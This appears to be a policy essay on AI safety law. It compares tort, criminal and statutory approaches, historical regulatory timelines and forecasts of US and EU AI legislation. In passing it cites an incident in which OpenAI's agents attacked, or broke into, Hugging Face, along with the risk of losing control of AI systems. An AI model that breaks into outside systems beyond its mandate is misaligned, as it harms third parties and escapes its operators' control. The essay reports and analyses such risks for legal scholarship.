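Executives can be guilty of some offences without intending any harm, but legislators have to create those offences. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act because rats had contaminated food in a warehouse under his authority. Congress has not created a similar offence for losing control of an AI system, and judges no longer create new crimes. Of the four bodies of law, criminal law depends most on a new statute.

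### The case for AI safety law as a field

Some law professors wanted to prepare for these problems before there were cases. In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Eight of the scholars then published a research agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), which argues for AI safety law as a field of scholarship.

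Their argument has three premises. The first is that AI will affect the whole of society. The second is that advanced systems could do large-scale harm to human life, limb and freedom, for example through biological attacks or mass surveillance, and that the danger will grow without adequate regulation. The third is that lawyers have particular expertise to contribute, because getting an AI system to do what people want resembles a problem they have always worked on. An agent, such as a broker or a company director, may pursue goals other than the client's, and contracts and fiduciary duties exist partly to prevent that.

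Some of the questions that Arbel and colleagues listed in March 2024 showed foresight, although their agenda covers eleven headings, from tax to the law of war, and at first sight resembles a law of the horse. They asked how tort law should assign liability when an AI system with no human user causes harm, and twenty-eight months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They also asked how far the government may go in investigating AI laboratories, and Bonta now accuses OpenAI of frustrating his subpoenas.

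The premises support a research programme more than a new body of law, because all three could be true while negligence and nuisance remained adequate. In Ruhl and Salzman's terms, the premises show that conditions are changing, but lawyers would still have to show which doctrines will fail. By Aagaard's test, the most promising common feature is that companies build systems whose behaviour they can't fully predict or inspect, and then let those systems act. That changes how the law applies in Bonta's case, but hardly matters to the copyright and licensing work that occupies most AI lawyers.

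### Tort law against catastrophe

Lawsuits after a disaster can compensate victims only if someone can pay. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs point out that Anthropic told investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. If the worst a company faces is bankruptcy, it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

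Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way round this in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, as courts already do for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. He would also require insurance for dangerous systems. His most original idea is for courts to add punitive damages when a system causes harm that the company can afford to pay for, but the accident shows that something much worse could have happened. The added damages would reflect the larger risk.

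Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller, related accident. A punitive award of $10 billion in the smaller case would make the company's expected payment the same $1 billion, which gives it the right incentive before release. In general, the award equals the expected loss from the catastrophe divided by the chance of the smaller accident.

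The scheme's main weakness is that it works only when smaller accidents are likely to happen before a catastrophe. If the smaller accident has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the formula requires an award of $1 trillion, which the company can't pay either.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, while other experts think it is close to zero. An award based on his figure could be thousands of times larger than one based on theirs.

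Existing law on punitive damages is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the plaintiff's actual damages would be constitutional, and in 2007 that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. It has allowed juries to consider harm that the conduct was likely to cause, but an unlikely catastrophe does not fit that rule well. California, where many of the companies are based, generally allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. Weil's plan to use tort law would therefore need a statute in California.

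### Harms that courts have seen and harms they have not

The sceptics can fairly say that general law has done more against AI companies in 2026 than any AI statute. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes light regulation, supported their argument when Florida sued OpenAI, writing that "No law has an AI exemption" (*Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The claims plaintiffs have filed now look fairly close to Dickinson's list of old doctrines that could cover AI. The suits also seem to affect companies before any verdict. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, although the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

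For harm to individual users, sceptics of new statutes have the better argument, because there is an identifiable victim, a company that can pay, and a recorded conversation for a jury to read. But lawsuits can be slow, and the Raines are still waiting 15 months after they sued.

Existing legal tools mostly fail for harm on a scale that no court has seen. Courts award damages only after people have died, and the company may no longer exist to pay them. Congress has regulated dangers that nobody had yet experienced, as it did with nuclear power. Sceptics object that an AI statute would have to guess at the danger, which is a reasonable objection to detailed rules.

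General law has one tool that works in advance, the injunction, and the nonprofits are trying to use it. Since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law to show that they lost money or property. The state's supreme court eased this in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation may count staff time it had to divert to fighting the practice. Even if the nonprofits meet this requirement, California courts can decline such cases when the remedy would require them to settle complex economic policy. The judges in *Boomer* held back for a similar reason, even though that case involved only one cement plant. A judge who granted the nonprofits' request would have to decide how dangerous a model may be, a question that Newsom's veto kept out of California's statutes in 2024.

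## How well past timing carries over to AI, with a worked forecast

Newsom's veto left open how dangerous a model is allowed to be, and the four histories give a rough idea of how long American law might take to decide. AI companies got their first binding safety duties less than three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, about as fast as Cambridge's DNA laboratories got theirs. It is harder to forecast when somebody will enforce those duties and when American law will limit the risk itself.

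### Reasons AI law might come faster

Few companies build frontier AI, so legislators can regulate it without touching most businesses. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have turned their June draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers that invest heavily in AI research and would require transparency and independent assessments from them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office.

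But a small industry is also easy to organise. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) contrasts a permissive approach, in which a technology spreads until somebody proves harm, with a precautionary one, in which lawmakers restrict it first. The permissive approach leaves the people harmed to get the law changed, while the precautionary one puts that burden on the companies. How soon anyone corrects a mistake then depends on the size, concentration and political power of each group. Copyright owners got a rule for removing material online, but libel victims did not. The possible victims of an AI catastrophe include nearly everyone, and hardly any of them are organised.

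Legislators also have existing laws to copy. Europe had decades of data protection and product safety law before it turned to AI, and California already made companies report data breaches. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) compares how quickly Europe moved towards regulating data protection and AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued data protection principles in 1980. The EU adopted its data protection directive in 1995, and it applied from 1998. For AI, the OECD issued principles in 2019 and the European Commission proposed a law in April 2021. The paper concludes that AI was moving towards regulation about twice as fast, but acknowledges that the OECD may have been late on data protection and early on AI.

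The two years for AI end at a proposal, while the fifteen for data protection end at a finished law, so comparing them exaggerates how much faster AI law has moved. The 2021 proposal mostly dealt with high-risk uses of AI, and those duties now start in December 2027, eight and a half years after the OECD's principles. Data protection took 18 years to reach the same stage. The estimate that AI law would develop twice as fast will therefore turn out about right, provided the EU does not postpone the duties again.

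The public also worried about AI early. Percy and colleagues cite a 2018 American survey in which 84% of people said AI needed careful management. In a 2019 poll across 27 countries, 48% wanted tighter rules on companies' use of AI and 20% disagreed. Early worry ought to help legislators act, but it also suggests that the public had noticed AI years before ChatGPT. If the count starts in 2018, the law took about seven years rather than three.

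AI may also make it cheaper to comply with AI regulation. Ohm (2025) argues in *Toward Compliance Zero* that the cost of complying with most rules will fall close to zero, which would remove a standard objection to them. Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, finds that the EU's AI Act mainly requires documents, summaries, risk assessments and staff training, all of which language models can at least help produce. He excludes the cost of changing the product itself, and accepts that companies cannot automate duties to consult the public or to have the board review a decision.

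In *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), software turned four policy documents into rules a computer can apply, for about $20 in total. The same work would have taken people tens of hours.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect more of the cost to remain than Ohm does. They cite NEPA as a warning about paperwork. According to a 2014 government report, the average environmental impact statement took 1,675 days to finish. The two usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they propose a compromise in which a legislature could pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Such a rule might be easier to pass, but nobody would know in advance when it would take effect.

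Cost probably does not delay duties on frontier developers, since a company with revenue above $500 million can afford to write a safety framework. It matters more for the EU's high-risk rules, which will also apply to small firms. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. Automation also helps much more with procedural duties, such as writing the report on a dangerous model, than with substantive ones, such as making the model safe.

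### Reasons it might come more slowly

Writers on law and technology often start from the "pacing problem", the idea that technology changes faster than the law can follow. Wallach and Marchant argue that the usual process will produce either no rules for fast-moving technologies or bad ones, which will probably be obsolete "by the time the ink dries". Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) applied Marchant's earlier version of the argument to AI.

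The first half of that prediction has failed for AI, because legislators did produce rules, but the second half is doing better. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the EU defined a "serious incident" with finished AI systems in mind and did not adapt the definition when it added the chapter on models. An incident counts if it causes death or serious harm to health, badly disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches laws protecting fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. LawAI thinks only the property and environment category could plausibly cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The definition in California's SB 53 may miss it too, though Newsom had signed the law only ten months earlier.

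Some of these writers conclude that legislators should hold back. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, calls soft law possibly the worst form of governance "except for all the others". Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, says that a widening gap between technology and law is often a reason to wait and see where problems arise. The Collingridge dilemma is a reason not to wait. A technology is easiest to control when nobody yet knows its effects, and by the time people know them, it is hard to change. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) links this dilemma to the pacing problem.

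Crootof and Ard think the focus on novelty is a mistake, because technologies keep raising the same three uncertainties: whether existing law applies, whether it still achieves its purpose, and which institution should update it. For frontier AI, the third could take the longest to resolve, because Congress has not decided whether states may regulate the companies developing it.

Congress has usually overridden state law on a new technology only when it had a federal rule to replace it, as Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* The best moment for Congress to step in seems to come after state rules start to conflict and before they become entrenched. California limited car exhaust in the early 1960s. Once New York and Pennsylvania considered limits too, carmakers asked for a national standard. Congress authorised one in 1965 and overrode the states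 in 1967, with an exception for California. In 2014 Vermont required labels on genetically modified food. President Obama signed a much weaker federal law in 2016, less than a month after Vermont's requirement took effect.

Fu and Phillips-Robins saw little conflict between state AI laws in September 2025. Three states have since enacted frontier AI laws, but they are similar enough that a company can follow all of them with one framework and a few additions. That gives AI companies less reason to accept a strict federal law than carmakers had in 1967.

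Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Federalism* that Congress and the states have always divided authority over a new technology step by step. Cities regulated electricity first, states took over from 1907, and Congress claimed the interstate trade in 1935. In November 2025, he thought the current effort would most likely produce no federal law, since a bill needs votes from both parties to pass the Senate. LawAI later called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said that Congress should not pass it as written and might not pass it soon. The number of state laws at stake is growing, and Just Security counts nearly 100 AI measures across 38 states.

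Rivalry between countries also discourages strict rules. In January 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to pursue American dominance in AI, and opponents of regulation often argue that regulating AI would help China. A similar fear of holding back an industry helped persuade the White House to regulate biotechnology under existing statutes in 1986. Rivalry between American states has so far led to stricter rules, with New York and Illinois each going a little further than California.

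Federal agencies also have less freedom to interpret statutes than they had in 1986. For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The EPA once regulated living microbes as "chemical substances", and an agency that similarly stretched an old law to cover AI models would have a harder time defending that reading in court today.

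The ruling matters less for the state frontier laws, which attorneys general have to enforce in court anyway, and it does not apply in Europe. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. Less deference does not always weaken a legal duty, either. In the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* case, judges made NEPA effective by rejecting an agency's narrow reading of it.

### How long each step took

The table below gives the years from when specialists noticed a problem, and from when the public did, to the first duty in force. It also gives the years from that duty to the first enforcement and to the first substantive duty. Specialists usually noticed a problem well before the public did. The specialist and public starting points are law journal articles on air pollution (1949) and the Santa Barbara oil spill (January 1969) for environmental law; the first internet law courses (about 1993–94)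 and Senator Exon's bill on online indecency (February 1995) for internet law; the fair information principles (1973) and the theft of California's payroll data (April 2002) for privacy; the phone call that made Paul Berg postpone an experiment (1971) and his appeal for a pause (July 1974) for recombinant DNA; and the Asilomar conference on AI (January 2017) and ChatGPT for AI.

| Field | First duty in force | Years since specialists noticed | Years since the public noticed | Years to first enforcement | Years to first substantive duty |
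|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | NEPA, January 1970 | 21 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Internet | Children's privacy act, April 2000 | About 6 | 5.2 | About 1 | 0 |
| Privacy | California's breach-notice law, July 2003 | 30 | 1.2 | No clear date | 1.5 |
| Biotechnology | Cambridge ordinance, February 1977 | About 6 | 2.6 | 9 | 0 |
| AI in the EU | Duties on general-purpose models, August 2025 | 8.6 | 2.7 | None after 1.3 | 0 |
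| AI in California | SB 53, January 2026 | 9.0 | 3.1 | None after 0.9 | None yet |

Some of these entries are debatable. Privacy law could start with Warren and Brandeis's 1890 article and end with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gives 80 years. The table uses the breach-notice law because it is the closest parallel to the incident reports in the AI laws. The breach-notice law has no clear enforcement date because ChoicePoint, the first famous case, paid its penalty largely under the older credit law. The nine years for biotechnology end in 1986, when the EPA fined Advanced Genetic Sciences under pesticide law. A zero means that the first duty already set a limit, as when Cambridge banned the most dangerous class of experiment.

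AI ranks in the middle from either starting point. NEPA came faster, but it bound only federal agencies. The Clean Air Act, which bound companies, came almost two years after the oil spill, and California's breach-notice law took 1.2 years. Cambridge's ordinance took about as long as the EU's AI duties but covered only one city. Counting from ChatGPT, binding duties on companies have come more slowly for AI than for air pollution or data breaches, but faster than for the internet.

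That ranking depends on starting with ChatGPT. The next table uses three starting dates and four definitions of a first duty.

| What counts as the first duty | From January 2017 (Asilomar AI conference) | From May 2019 (OECD principles) | From November 2022 (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI-specific duty: Illinois's law on AI analysis of video job interviews, January 2020 | 3.0 years | 0.6 | 2.9 years too early |
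| EU duties on general-purpose models, August 2025 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| SB 53, January 2026 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| A federal safety duty on frontier developers | More than 9.9 | More than 7.5 | More than 4.0 |

Moving the start from 2022 to 2017 triples the EU's figure. The definition matters just as much. The Illinois law requires employers to tell applicants about the AI and get their consent. That isn't a duty to prevent serious harm, but it shows that legislators were regulating particular uses of AI before most people had tried a chatbot. The EU's bans on a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, have applied since February 2025, and using that date would cut its figure from 2.7 years to 2.2. Depending on these choices, an advocate could honestly describe AI law as either very fast or very slow.

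Enforcement dates depend just as much on what is counted. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. This was enforcement against an AI company, but under the GDPR, which is not an AI safety law.

### What the past intervals imply for AI

Adding the past intervals to AI's own dates gives these ranges.

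| Event still to come | Past interval | Date this gives |
|---|---|---|
| First penalty or order under SB 53 | 4 months to 9 years after the duty starts | May 2026, already past, to early 2035 |
| First EU fine over a general-purpose model | The same, from August 2026, when the Commission's powers began | December 2026 to mid-2035 |
| An American substantive duty on frontier developers | 0 to 1.5 years after the first procedural duty | January 2026, already past, to mid-2027 |
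| That duty fully applied or confirmed in court | 10 to 12 years after the first procedural duty | 2036 to 2038 |

The children's privacy act is the closest match to SB 53 for predicting first enforcement. It also set out fairly specific duties and relied mainly on public officials to enforce them, and the FTC brought its first cases within about a year. The same interval would put the first enforcement of SB 53 in early 2027. NEPA is a poorer match because conservation groups could sue under it, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. The first SB 53 case could take longer than the FTC's did, because the FTC could choose among thousands of websites and California has only a handful of large developers to watch. First enforcement could still fall in the early part of the range if Bonta added an SB 53 claim to his suit against OpenAI and won or settled it.

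The range for a substantive duty looks surprisingly narrow. If no American legislature has imposed one on frontier developers by July 2027, AI will have been slower at this step than all four earlier fields. New York nearly imposed one, but Hochul and the legislature removed it before it took effect.

The quick dates are also misleading because a substantive duty can be law for years before it has much effect. Carmakers did not have to meet the full exhaust limits of 1970 until the early 1980s, and the *Wyndham* ruling came a decade after California's data security rule. A similar delay would postpone a firm American limit on AI risk to the late 2030s.

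Regulators could shorten that last step. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments need a system for making rules as well as the rules themselves, and lists registration of frontier models as one example. New York's new office could fill that role for the RAISE Act. If it started in January 2027 and took 19 months, as the courts did with NEPA, the law would be settled by August 2028.

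A federal duty is harder to date. Congress replaced Vermont's labelling law after two years, and it overrode state limits on car exhaust perhaps five or six years after California acted. Counted from Newsom's signing of SB 53 in September 2025, those intervals would put a federal law between late 2027 and about 2031. But Fu and Phillips-Robins studied cases in which Congress did preempt the states, and Congress still hasn't replaced the states' breach-notice laws after 23 years. If Congress displaced SB 53 before anyone enforced it, the wait for a first penalty would start again under the new law.

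None of these ranges has a probability attached. They come from four fields that people study because the law eventually imposed duties there, which leaves out subjects such as nanotechnology. Even in those four fields, some duties never came. Thirty years after Section 230, American online services still owe no general duty to the victims of their users' posts, and Congress never passed the recombinant DNA bills. Duties that never came have no interval to measure, so they don't lengthen any of the ranges in the table.

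### Published forecasts and betting markets

Most published forecasts are about whether Congress will restrict AI by the end of a particular year. In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a federal law substantively regulating AI would pass before January 1, 2026. The law had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, which could be safety or transparency standards, bans on particular uses, or enforceable compliance rules. Executive orders did not count. The forecasters' final estimate was 1%, and no such law passed.

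Betting markets use stricter terms. On Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on future events, *AILEGISLATION* pays out only if a new law restricts products that use large language models. The law must forbid their creation, limit their training, prevent certain uses, or restrict trade in them with other countries. *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, on the rival exchange Polymarket, similarly lists bans on creating or releasing models and limits on training. Neither list includes publishing a framework or reporting incidents, so a federal copy of SB 53 would probably leave both markets at "no", though it would have satisfied the RAND question. The Senate draft, which Stan reported would let the government block unsafe models, should count for both.

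Around June 3, 2026, traders gave Kalshi's event a 17% chance by the end of the year (ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*). Polymarket's price was 9% the same day (ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*). Kalshi's broader terms, which include trade restrictions, may explain part of the gap. Both prices date from just before Roll Call reported the House draft and months before the Senate draft.

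Neither price deserves much weight. Kalshi's question had only $31 of trading in the previous day and about $7,100 in total. Polymarket's price had been 28% earlier, when total trading was $98,173. By June the total was about $99,000, so roughly a thousand dollars of trading seems to have moved the price by 19 points. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* listed the 2025 version of Kalshi's question at 1 cent, or about 1%.

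*What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, gave 43% odds to restrictions on pornographic deepfakes by January 3, 2027, 23% to increased liability for harm caused by AI, and 13% to restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of computing. These odds probably predate the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which would have settled the deepfake question. The order is still plausible, since Congress acted first to protect identifiable victims.

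The market prices are compatible with the historical ranges, which put a substantive duty in 2027 at the earliest now that most of 2026 has passed without one. But all these market questions are about Congress, and the next test of AI safety duties may come from Bonta or the European Commission. None covers when either will first penalise a company under a law written for AI.
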